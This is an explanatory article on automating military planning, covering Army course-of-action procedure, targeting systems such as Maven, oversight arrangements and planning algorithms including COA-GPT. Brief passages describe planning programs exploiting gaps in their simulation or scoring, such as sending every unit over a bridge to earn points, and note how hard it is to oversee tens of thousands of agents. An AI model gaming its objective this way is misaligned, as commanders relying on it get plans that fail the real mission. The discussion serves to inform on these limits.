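# AI in Military Command: Automated Planning, Simulation and Responsibility

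## How a military headquarters plans and decides

A military headquarters is the group of people who help a commander decide what a force will do and turn that decision into orders. Officers collect reports, estimate what the enemy will do, write possible plans, test them on a map and make a recommendation to the commander. Armed forces are now giving parts of this work to software. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) explains why from a South Korean point of view: units move faster, sensors and weapons reach further and armies have fewer soldiers, so a headquarters has more ground to watch and more information to process.

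A course of action is a possible plan that states who does what, where, when and with what support. The U.S. Army's procedure for producing and choosing among courses of action is easy to study because the Army publishes its manuals, and other forces work in much the same way. Park and colleagues divide planning into mission analysis followed by the development, analysis and choice of courses of action. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* likewise puts wargaming the courses of action before comparing them.

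### Command, control and intent

Command is the authority to direct forces. Control is the procedures and systems that carry out those directions and report the results. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on the subject, describes control as closer to a science, since a staff can measure movement rates, supply consumption and the effects of weapons. Command depends more on judgement and belongs to an individual, not a headquarters. Commanders may delegate authority, but they remain responsible for how subordinates use it. Software fits most easily into control. But choosing a course of action is an act of command, and the commander's choice rests on a great deal of control work done by others.

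The U.S. Army prefers mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates the purpose and leave them the method. No one person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with the number of them, and the officer on the spot often sees the situation better. The Army traces the idea to Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857 and thought that no plan held with any certainty past the first meeting with the enemy's main force. The Army's American example is a letter of April 1864, in which Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and push as far inland as he could, but left the method to him. Sherman sent back his own plan within days.

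This only works if subordinates know what their superior wants to achieve. They learn it from the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, which guides them when the plan no longer fits. The Army wants the statement to be no longer than a brief paragraph and clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. It also wants commanders to prepare it personally. Field Marshal William Slim, whom the manual quotes, recalled that throughout the Second World War he drafted only the intention in his operation orders and left the rest to others, because he always had someone who could do it better.

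Mission command is a matter of degree, though. The U.S. Army lists river crossings ("wet gap crossings" in its jargon) among the operations that may need tighter central control, because many units have to act together in a short time. Even in these operations, it expects subordinates to use their initiative once their orders stop making sense.

### A brigade at a river

In this invented example, a colonel commands a brigade of about 4,000 soldiers. At six in the morning the division, the next headquarters up, orders the brigade to seize a river crossing beside a town within 24 hours so that the rest of the division can cross. The brigade has three fighting battalions, an artillery battalion, and engineers with enough floating bridge for one crossing. The town stands on the far bank, and a road bridge runs into its southern edge. About 10,000 people lived there before the war, and nobody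 knows how many remain. An enemy battalion holds the far bank, and an enemy reserve with tanks waits about two hours away by road.

The staff will come up with three courses of action:

- **Direct:** attack along the main road and over the road bridge, with heavy artillery fire, into the edge of the town.
- **Upstream:** lay the floating bridge six kilometres to the north, cross there, and take the road bridge from behind.
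- **Helicopter:** land one battalion on the far bank after dark to seize the far end of the road bridge, while the other two drive for the near end.

### From the mission to the order

A brigade turns the division's order into its own through a seven-step procedure that the Army calls the military decision-making process. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* gives the fullest account of what the staff does in each step. The handbook is older, but the procedure is still in force. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), on large-scale combat operations, reports that it remains the primary planning process for division staffs, but that they struggle to find enough people for their planning cells.

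**Receipt of mission** is mostly about allocating time. The executive officer, who runs the staff, works out how many of the 24 hours the headquarters can spend on planning, what each section must produce, and by when. The staff gathers maps, the division's order and its own current assessments. The colonel gives initial guidance, including which parts of the process to shorten, and the staff sends the battalions a first warning order so they can start moving before a plan exists.

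The assessments are called running estimates, and every later step uses them. Each staff section continuously updates its own estimate of whether the current operation is going as the commander intended and whether the force can support the next one. The intelligence section covers the enemy, the logistics section covers fuel and ammunition, and the engineers cover the floating bridge. Each estimate should include facts, assumptions, the state of friendly and enemy forces, civil considerations, and conclusions with a recommendation and its risks.

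*Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 2* (Center for Army Lessons Learned, 2025), whose four writers have long experience of Army staff exercises, says commanders frequently leave meetings without what they need to decide, because staffs brief raw numbers instead of conclusions. In the paper's example, if the facts are two, four and three, the commander needs the total, nine. For the brigade, "the engineers have one floating bridge" is a fact, from which the commander needs an estimate such as "We can bridge the river once, and if artillery hits the bridge we have no second try before the deadline." The paper partly blames the standard templates, which put conclusions at the end. Software can have the same problem, since a screen that shows every vehicle's fuel level may help the commander no more than the old slides did.

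**Mission analysis** defines the problem. The staff reads the division's order for stated tasks, such as seizing the crossing, and implied ones, which may include keeping a road open for fleeing residents. The intelligence section studies the ground, the weather, the civilians and the enemy, and writes out at least the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. Here the enemy will most likely defend the bank and blow up the road bridge when the attack begins. The most dangerous possibility is that it lets one battalion cross, destroys the bridge behind that battalion and counterattacks with the reserve. Park and colleagues stress the importance of this work, since even well-made friendly plans may fail if they rest on a wrong prediction of the enemy.

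When the staff lacks facts, it makes assumptions, and the handbook allows only those that are both likely to be true and necessary for planning to continue. The brigade might assume that the road bridge can carry tanks. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that an unstated assumption may do more harm than a stated one that turns out to be wrong. At the end of the step, the staff gives the colonel a problem statement, a mission statement (who, what, when, where and why, seldom how) and a briefing. The colonel responds with an initial intent and planning guidance, which can name courses of action to examine and rule others out. The staff also sets the criteria for judging the courses of action at this stage, so that nobody can later choose criteria to suit a favourite.

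**Course of action development** begins with a comparison of strengths, including factors that are hard to measure, such as morale and training. The staff then brainstorms. Each idea must be feasible with the time and resources available, acceptable in losses and risk, suitable to the commander's intent, distinguishable from the others, and complete. Ideas must be distinguishable because staffs tend to write one good course of action and add weak alternatives, usually without meaning to. The colonel receives a written statement and a sketch map for each of the three courses of action, with the reasons behind them, and may change any of them or tell the staff to start again.

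**Course of action analysis** is a wargame, an exercise in which players, human or machine, make decisions against an opponent and see the consequences. In a brigade headquarters, the operations officer plays the friendly force, the intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win, and the executive officer keeps order. They work in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. If time is short, they can wargame a single critical area, such as a river crossing site, which is one of the handbook's examples.

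In one turn of Upstream, the engineers might start laying the floating bridge at ten at night. The intelligence officer, playing the enemy, has a drone spot them and sends the enemy reserve north. The operations officer responds by shelling the road and putting two companies across in boats. The staff notes that the plan needs boats, that the artillery must be in range of that road by ten, and that the colonel will face a decision if the reserve moves before midnight. By the end, the staff has a corrected version of each course of action, a table matching every unit's tasks to times and expected enemy moves, and a list of the decisions to come.

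Staffs can do all this with a map, a sand table or a computer simulation, which models how an operation unfolds over time under stated rules. Human players can use the simulation as their game board, or it can run without players, in which case software must also take the intelligence officer's role.

Human staffs often wargame poorly. In *War-Gaming*, Army captain Schuler calls it the least understood step of the process and says units seldom practise it. According to a U.S. Army professional publication, the Army's schools teach no standard wargame for this step, so staffs improvise rules and hope that someone present has done it well before. The U.S. Army wrote a newer handbook, *Military Decision-Making Process*, to reverse bad trends that exercises had shown in the process as a whole. Anyone judging a machine's wargame should compare it with how staffs wargame in practice, as well as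 with the ideal in the manual.

**Course of action comparison** comes only after the wargame; during it, the staff should not rank anything. A common tool is the decision matrix. The staff scores each course of action on each criterion, multiplies by a weight for the criterion's importance, and adds up. The executive officer normally proposes the criteria and weights, and the commander adjusts them. For the brigade, with 3 for the best of the three courses of action on each criterion and 1 for the worst, it might look like this:

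| Criterion (weight) | Direct | Upstream | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (3) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Few friendly casualties (2) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Little harm to the town (2) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Simplicity (1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | **16** | **17** | **15** |

Upstream wins by a point. Lowering the weight on harm to the town from 2 to 1 changes the totals to 15, 14 and 13, so Direct wins, even though the situation and the plans are the same. Ranks also hide how large the differences between plans are. Upstream scores 1 for speed whether it takes twelve hours or twenty-three, and with a deadline of twenty-four the colonel would want to know which. The matrix helps the staff argue about the plans, but treating the total as a finding is dangerous. At the decision briefing, the staff gives the colonel its recommendation, along with the assumptions, the course of each wargame, the risks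 and any serious internal disagreement.

At **course of action approval**, the commander may accept one of the three courses of action, alter one, or reject them all and restart development. An altered plan goes back through the wargame. The commander then issues final guidance, including how much risk to accept, and needs the division's consent for any risk that might wreck the division's mission.

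In **orders production**, the staff turn the commander's choice into instructions. A standard Army order has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment (mainly supply and medical support), and command and signal. Under mission command, the order gives each battalion a task and a purpose and leaves out the method where possible. If the colonel has chosen Upstream, the order will set the place of the bridging and its timing to the minute, because the engineers, artillery and infantry depend on one another there. It can specify much less about how the lead battalion gets from the far bank to the town. Meanwhile, the staff sections keep updating their running estimates, and they may have to start planning again if the enemy reserve moves early.

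### Software on the staff

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes. The term covers both a program that predicts fuel use and one that ranks courses of action. The important difference between such systems is how much of the analysis the software does before the person sees anything.

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and write. Given the division's order and the running estimates, it could draft a mission statement or propose a fourth way over the river. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and data without instruction at each step. If told to find the best crossing site, an agent might query the map database, request drone images, run a simulation on four sites, drop two and write up the others. Many agents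 use a language model as their main component, and either kind of software can be part of a decision-support system.

### Degrees of human involvement

Software can also act on a decision, which raises the question of what role the human plays. Suppose enemy guns open fire on the floating bridge during the crossing. A radar locates the guns, and software picks a friendly battery that can hit them.

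In one arrangement, often called having a human "in the loop", an officer must approve each action before anything fires. In another, with a human "on the loop", the software sends the battery its order after, say, twenty seconds unless the officer stops it. If the officer is too busy or confused to respond, the battery holds its fire under the first arrangement but fires under the second.

In the remaining arrangement, a human sets limits beforehand. Before the crossing, the colonel decides that the software may order fire only at guns that are already shooting, only inside a marked area, never within 500 metres of a house, and only until noon. Within those limits, nobody reviews individual strikes. The colonel still makes a decision, but earlier, with more time to think and less knowledge of what will happen that night, so the label "out of the loop", which some people use, is misleading.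 The arrangement resembles a mission order to a subordinate, but a battalion commander who receives such an order also knows its purpose, can depart from it when it stops making sense, and answers to the colonel for the result.

These distinctions fit firing better than planning. A colonel who approves a course of action is in the loop by any definition. But if software wrote the three options, played the enemy in the wargame and proposed the weights in the matrix, the colonel may not have seen most of the choices that produced the recommendation.

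## Which parts of command are being automated

Software now assembles much of the information a headquarters uses to understand the situation, and it proposes some of the options, mostly for striking individual targets. There is much less public evidence that software tests whole plans in simulation for commanders, although several armed forces want it to.

The U.S. military has used planning software for more than thirty years. In 1991, around the time of the Gulf War, transport planners began using the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART). They entered what had to move and by when, and DART calculated whether the available ships and aircraft could move it in time. The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), begun in 1996, automated more of the planning. An officer entered a sketch of a course of action, and CADET broke it down into tasks for each unit, with timings,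 likely enemy reactions and estimates of losses and fuel. Staff still had to devise the course of action themselves, but CADET could fill in most of the table that tells each unit what to do and when. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later tried to add continuous simulation in a programme called Deep Green.

DART and CADET both started from an idea that a person supplied. The newer systems start from incoming reports, and their builders want some of them to supply the idea as well. The main ones correspond to the planning steps roughly as follows:

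| System | Planning work it takes over | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (United States, NATO) | Running estimates; matching weapons to targets | In wide use, including in war |
| Delta (Ukraine) | Running estimates | In wide use in war |
| Agent Network (United States) | Course of action development, starting with targeting | Launched June 2026; extent of use unknown |
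| Thunderforge (United States) | Course of action development and analysis | Under contract since 2025; results unknown |
| WarMatrix (U.S. Air Force) | Wargames about future forces and concepts | First use in March 2026 |
| Ender's Foundry (United States) | Simulation, which could support course of action analysis | Announced January 2026; no known delivery |

### Gathering the picture

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is the clearest public account of what an operator does with the system. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals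 and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at U.S. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target, and an analyst checks the label. The operator can select the target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The operator picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen.

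Maven updates the intelligence section's running estimate and does a small, fast version of course of action comparison for one target at a time. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the operator compares weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. As with the colonel's decision matrix, the choice of criteria can determine the result, and a criterion that nobody has entered has no effect on it.

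Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. In March the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make Maven a permanent programme with its own funding by the end of September. The Pentagon also asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven under its Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters initiative.

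The number of Maven users does not show how many use it for planning, though. Palantir's non-exhaustive list of Maven's main functions includes "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" but not wargaming. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026), anonymous sources cautioned that the Pentagon had disclosed little evidence that Maven's command-and-control functions were moving beyond fragmented deployments.

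Automation of supply is further behind than automation of targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the conference that Harper covered that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but could not yet connect its supply data from the factory to the front. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), given to Congress in May, describes a tool for supply decisions that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command is developing. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical experts sat with U.S. Transportation Command staff during the war with Iran and prototyped dozens of apps. DART dealt with transport in 1991, and much of the newer transport software is still at the prototype stage 35 years later.

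### Proposing options

Language models extend Maven from showing the battlefield to helping plan operations. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the agency that handles U.S. satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. In 2023, Palantir published a demonstration of functions it planned to build, in which an analyst types questions about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action, and moves parts of one forward in the same window. CSIS finds the demonstration consistent with Batir's description, but this is weaker evidence than a documented case of a headquarters planning an operation this way.

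The Pentagon wants AI agents to do such work routinely. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy built around seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, covers agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.)

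Agent Network launched in June. Its main contractors are Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, and its partners are the Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The trade publication MeriTalk reports that the agents will recommend courses of action, and that they will first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting.

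"Options" could mean a list of aircraft that can hit one truck, or three different ways of getting a brigade over a river. The Pentagon's announcement is mostly about targeting, which suggests that the first meaning is closer to what existing systems do. The Pentagon also stresses that the agents do not select or strike targets and that commanders make every decision. Both claims can be true even if the commander sees only the few options the agents put forward.

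Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* cites one skeptic of such agents, Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. Sikka argues that a language model performs only a limited number of operations for each word or part of a word it produces, so it must go wrong on tasks that need more computation. This argument is reasonable for a model working alone, but much less convincing for an agent that can reason at length or hand the calculation to a route planner or a simulation. The quality of the resulting options has to be tested directly, as the Air Force has begun to do in its DASH trials, in which officers and software write courses of action for the same problems.

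Thunderforge is an earlier attempt at the same thing. The Washington Times (2025) reported in March that Scale AI had won the main contract, to bring AI agents into military planning and operations. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, intended it first for the Indo-Pacific and European commands, and wanted simulation and wargaming tools as well as planning ones. As described, it is the closest match to the middle of the Army's seven steps. But neither the January strategy nor Stanley's evidence to Congress mentions it by name, and there is no public account of a staff using it on a real plan.

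### Testing plans in simulation

Ender's Foundry, the pace-setting project for simulation, is presumably named after Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy wins a real war that he believes is a training simulation. The strategy's only sentence on the project is about speeding up "AI-enabled simulation capabilities" with feedback loops between simulation and development and between simulation and operations. The idea seems to be that simulated results guide what engineers build and how units fight, while data from real units corrects the simulation. Stanley told Congress that the project is a simulation environment for improving how people and machines work together and for developing new tactics, that it uses data from live exercises, and that DARPA is a partner. Neither description mentions testing a commander's courses of action during an operation, although the same simulation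 might be used for that.

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any results from Ender's Foundry. The strategy gave every project six months, until early July 2026, for a first demonstration by its users. In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department had missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status. In September, the website of the Pentagon's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office still described Ender's Foundry with wording from January and listed no results. The strategy has classified annexes, so there may be activity that is not public.

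In *All Players*, a Defense Innovation Unit call to industry that closed in June 2026, the Pentagon admits that it "lacks the ability to rehearse, validate and iterate" its operational plans at the scale and speed it needs. It asks mostly for reconfigurable cockpits, headsets and secure networks, so that more than 100 people can train together in one simulated battle. People would still do the rehearsing, and the prototypes would take a year or two.

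In March 2026, more than 150 people took part in a two-week Air Force wargame, the first to use a system called WarMatrix. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), they played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of the simulated war, and physics-based models helped to determine the results, a process wargamers call adjudication. The Air Force describes human judgement as central to adjudication, but an Air Force official quoted by the simulation association NTSA had a different ambition: "Instead of humans doing it, we can do it virtually." The difference matters because the adjudicator decides outcomes such as whether the floating bridge survives the shelling. The March game dealt with concepts and forces for future conflicts, which leaves a staff far more time than a brigade with 24 hours has.

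The next step is to automate the players. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that in late 2025 the Air Force asked industry for games in which an AI agent represents "every entity". Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said on 30 November 2026 that the tools his staff use to explore friendly courses of action would work equally well for the enemy's. At the river, software would then take over the intelligence officer's part. Niewood also conceded that adversaries may think differently, which is a reason for caution about using the same tools on both sides.

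Niewood called the technology "SI", short for "super intelligence", now the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, but in American military statements from late 2026 the term can refer to any of the software described here.

### Programmes outside the United States

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for Allied Command Operations. NATO DIANA, the alliance's innovation accelerator, has since chosen ten companies to add further tools and show them to NATO staff in a simulated setting by December 2026. Each company receives €100,000, enough for little more than a trial.

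Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised that a "digital targeting web" would connect sensors, headquarters and weapons by 2027. The British Army had tried an early version, ASGARD, during an exercise in Estonia that May. Like Maven, ASGARD is mainly a way of finding and striking targets faster.

Ukraine has much more experience of using such software in combat. Its Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on a shared map, and other Ukrainian software picks out vehicles in drone video. In a 2024 CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar asked whether Ukraine already had the integrated command and control that the Pentagon had been trying to build since 2019. Delta automates the work of assembling the map, but as far as public accounts show, officers still write the plans.

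The evidence from China is mostly about intentions and experiments. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 Georgetown University study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020 and found that their purposes included simulation and command and control. Contracts show what the buyers want but provide much less evidence of what works. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at a college of China's National Defence University had built an "AI commander", confined to the laboratory, that takes the supreme commander's role in large computer wargames.

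In October 2025, Reuters reported on a system that a team at Xi'an Technological University had built using the Chinese language model DeepSeek. The team said the system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. That is about five milliseconds per scenario, so either many computers shared the work or each scenario was very simple. The speed also does not show whether the scenarios were realistic.

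### Use in war

The 2026 war with Iran is the best-documented use of these systems by the United States. Pentagon officials have confirmed that Maven supported Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign that began in February, and that U.S. forces struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. According to CSIS, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS thinks was possible before the system existed.

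The role of language models is less certain. Kane and Chaudhry, relying on the *Washington Post*, write that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This is a stronger claim than saying that Maven helped with 1,000 strikes. "Generate" is also vague. It could mean finding new targets, or the very different job of sorting and writing up a list of the kind armed forces prepare long before a war. According to press reports, Claude was also used in the American capture of Nicolás Maduro, the former Venezuelan president, through a Palantir system that the reports do not identify.

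The claims about speed are hard to interpret too. Stanley told Congress that targeting timelines had shrunk "from days into seconds" and, a page later, that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. These are presumably different parts of the process, but Stanley did not explain how anyone had measured them. The published figures establish only that software sped up targeting on a very large scale. They don't show how many targets were wrong, how long a person looked at each one, or whether software wrote or compared any course of action for the campaign as a whole.

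In its war in Gaza, too, the Israeli military has confirmed less use of AI than has been alleged. It has said it uses a system called the Gospel to help produce targets quickly. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, citing anonymous intelligence officers, that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The military denied using AI to identify militants and called its systems tools for analysts.

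### The case for automating

Supporters of automation usually start with the volume of data. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that before such software his people spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. This is a strong argument for automating how the picture of the battlefield is put together, but a weaker one for automating the choice between courses of action, because commanders making that choice often have too many figures already and too few conclusions drawn from them.

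The second argument is about the opponent's speed. The January strategy calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". In it, the secretary of war tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users want. Industry makes the same case. The Brennan Center, which is critical of the rush, quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, as saying that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China through too much regulation and bureaucracy.

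If planning is what holds a force up, a headquarters that plans in an hour can upset one that needs a day, because the slower side's orders will fit a situation that has passed. If software wrote the colonel's three courses of action in ten minutes, the battalions would gain useful hours to prepare, but the floating bridge would take as long to lay as before. In Iran, faster targeting exposed a different limit, and Stanley asked in September whether American supply chains could sustain such a rate of strikes for months or years. The race argument also depends on opponents fielding fast planning software, which the public evidence on China does not yet show. If they do field it, both sides will have less time to check their software's recommendations, and perhaps neither will gain much.

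The third argument is that headquarters must become smaller and harder to find. A large command post has hundreds of people, rows of vehicles and many radios. *The Graveyard of Command Posts*, by Beagle, Slider and Arrol, describes how Ukrainian forces repeatedly struck Russian command posts at Chornobaivka, near Kherson, in 2022. If software does the work of many officers, the rest can split up and keep moving. Supporters point to the U.S. 18th Airborne Corps, where about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That example compares exercises with a war, and it covers only targeting.

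A small headquarters may also depend on distant computers. Stanley told Congress that Iran had aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. The Pentagon's answer is to build portable data centres that can work without a connection, but these also need power, transport and protection.

### What the January strategy leaves out

The strategy's paragraph on "Responsible AI" tells officials to avoid models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses, and to write "any lawful use" into contracts. The unclassified text never mentions the law of war, harm to civilians, human judgement over the use of force, or the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 (that it be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). The omission repeals no older rule, but the strategy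 orders the AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with it and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, including those for testing. It also threatens the budgets of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, which discourages commanders from practising without it.

Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers to automation were overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the means to evaluate what it adopts. Older military AI did one task and stayed the same, so one round of testing could remain valid for years, whereas language models do many tasks and change constantly. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made reliability and control one of its four pillars, but it named no office responsible for them and directed no money to the work. Kane and Chaudhry add that rushing adoption may backfire, because officers who do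 not know how a model fails will learn to distrust it and work around it.

The number of agents makes oversight harder. By May 2026 the Pentagon's general AI platform had deployed over 60,000 agents, most of which presumably do office work. A defence intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and the outlet reported that governing them all will be nearly impossible. The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing" and oversight for Agent Network, but its announcement includes no test, standard or result for judging that promise.

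Even a well-tested system may soon change. Anthropic rejected the "any lawful use" wording because it wanted to keep its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and by May it had cleared eight AI suppliers for its most secret networks, up from one. The strategy also requires new models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. A staff could therefore learn what mistakes one model tends to make, and a month later be planning with another that makes different mistakes through the same interface.

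## How software writes courses of action

In a planning program, a course of action is usually a list of assignments for the units. The difficulty is the number of possible lists. There are about two quintillion ways to spread 16 platoons over 14 places, even before deciding when each should move. A human staff thinks of three sensible plans and ignores the rest. Programs can improve rough plans by trial and error, learn from simulated battles, or draw on what people have written about tactics. Some designs combine these methods.

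### Searching through thousands of plans

A search program makes many plans, scores each one and uses the best to make more. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the Swedish Defence Research Agency for a mechanised battalion. In the paper's scenario, the battalion defends Rådmansö, near the town of Norrtälje, against 16 enemy platoons advancing west.

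The user first marks 14 boxes on the map where fighting is likely and enters the road distances between them. The program also needs the type of every platoon, the enemy's routes and arrival times, and tables of expected losses and rates of advance from U.S. Army teaching material. It then gives a starting box for each friendly platoon and the moves and fights that the simulation predicts will follow.

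The program uses a statistical method to choose 256 arrangements spread evenly across the possibilities, then simulates and scores each one. To make a new arrangement, it sometimes picks an existing one, favouring the better ones, and moves a single platoon to another box, usually a nearby one. At other times it uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding by combining two good arrangements. Each platoon takes its place from one of the two at random, with an occasional random change. Each new arrangement joins the 256, and the program discards the worst of the 257. It makes new arrangements in rounds of 12 and stops when 17 rounds in a row add nothing to the best 40.

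With ten platoons, the program tried about 4,500 of nearly 290 billion possible arrangements, which took about seven and a half minutes on 12 processor cores. It therefore cannot guarantee the best plan, only one that does well by its own scoring. A plan's score, where lower is better, is the enemy strength that gets through, plus a fifth of friendly losses, minus a tenth of enemy losses. With those weights, the program would trade up to 5.5 units of friendly strength to stop one more unit of enemy strength. A commander might accept that rate at the last line of defence but not a day earlier, so someone has to ask the commander whether it is acceptable.

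Another problem is that the best plans tend to be nearly identical. Schubert and colleagues point out that a commander who sees a single recommendation can only accept or reject it, and may ignore the system. Their program therefore groups similar plans and shows the best of each group. With seven platoons, it found 51 groups, only two of which contained a plan that stopped the enemy. The grouping serves the same purpose as the U.S. Army's rule that courses of action must be distinguishable.

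A search typically goes wrong by exploiting whatever the model leaves out. In the Swedish scenario, seven platoons can stop sixteen, but the sixteen follow fixed routes whatever happens to them, the program knows those routes and their timings in advance, and the simulation ignores terrain and weather. The best plan has one platoon delaying the enemy well forward while five wait further back for the main fight. An officer would recognise the idea, but would not expect the enemy to keep advancing towards the five waiting platoons.

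### Learning from simulated battles

A search starts again with every new problem, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its computation beforehand, in training. A program gives orders to units in a simulation, at first more or less at random, and gains points for good results and loses them for bad ones. It then adjusts itself so that orders that led to high scores become more likely. Once trained, it takes the current situation as input and produces the next order for each unit, so it can respond when the enemy does something new.

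Goecks and Waytowich (2024) report in *COA-GPT* that the best earlier program for one river-crossing scenario had needed 112,000 simulated battles to train. A new map or a different mix of units generally means training again, and the colonel's brigade could do that within 24 hours only if someone had already built a good simulation of that river. The trained program also gives no reasons for its orders. Park and colleagues consider this a significant concern with any system that learns to turn raw data directly into an output, because officers have to account for their plans and show that they fit doctrine.

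Scoring by points can also lead a program to a bad plan. If it earns ten points for every unit that crosses a bridge, it may send every unit across, including the artillery the colonel needs on the near bank.

One way to reduce the computation needed is to let the program choose from a small vocabulary of meaningful actions instead of every possible movement. In *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024) did this in a version of StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game that researchers often use to simulate battles. They added sea and undersea forces to the game and trained the program on a simplified model that ran about 10,000 times faster than real time. They report that the vocabulary also made the plans easier for people to interpret. However, the program cannot use any tactic that its vocabulary cannot express.

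### COA-GPT: a language model with doctrine and a map

A language model needs no training on the particular battle because it can work from a written description. The best-known early demonstration is COA-GPT, which Goecks and Waytowich built at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory using OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. It is now dated because language models have improved greatly since, but later work still refers to it.

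COA-GPT receives one long piece of text that gives the model the role of a commander's assistant, states the mission, describes the river and its bridges, and lists every unit on both sides with its type and coordinates. The text includes only a few sentences of doctrine, which name six forms of manoeuvre and the basic offensive and defensive tasks. Any other tactical knowledge comes from the model's general training. A second version also receives a satellite image with the units marked on it.

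Within seconds, the model returns a plan with a name, a short description and one command for every friendly unit. Each command tells the unit either to go to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. The commander can ask for changes in ordinary English. The instructions also require the model to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable, which are four of the Army's five tests for a course of action. However, nothing checks the explanation, so a plan that the model calls feasible may not be.

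Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT on a scenario called TigerClaw, in a version of StarCraft II with units altered to resemble real ones. Sixteen friendly units start west of a river with four bridges and must cross it, destroy 17 hostile units and seize an objective on the far side. The score rises by ten points when a friendly unit crosses a bridge or an enemy unit is destroyed, and falls by ten when a friendly unit retreats over a bridge or is lost.

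Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and the researchers played each plan ten times. They compared the scores with published results for two reinforcement-learning programs and with the scores of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. Without human comments, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than both learning programs, and the version with the image scored about the same as them. After two rounds of human comments, the best version scored 3.4% below the expert's average.

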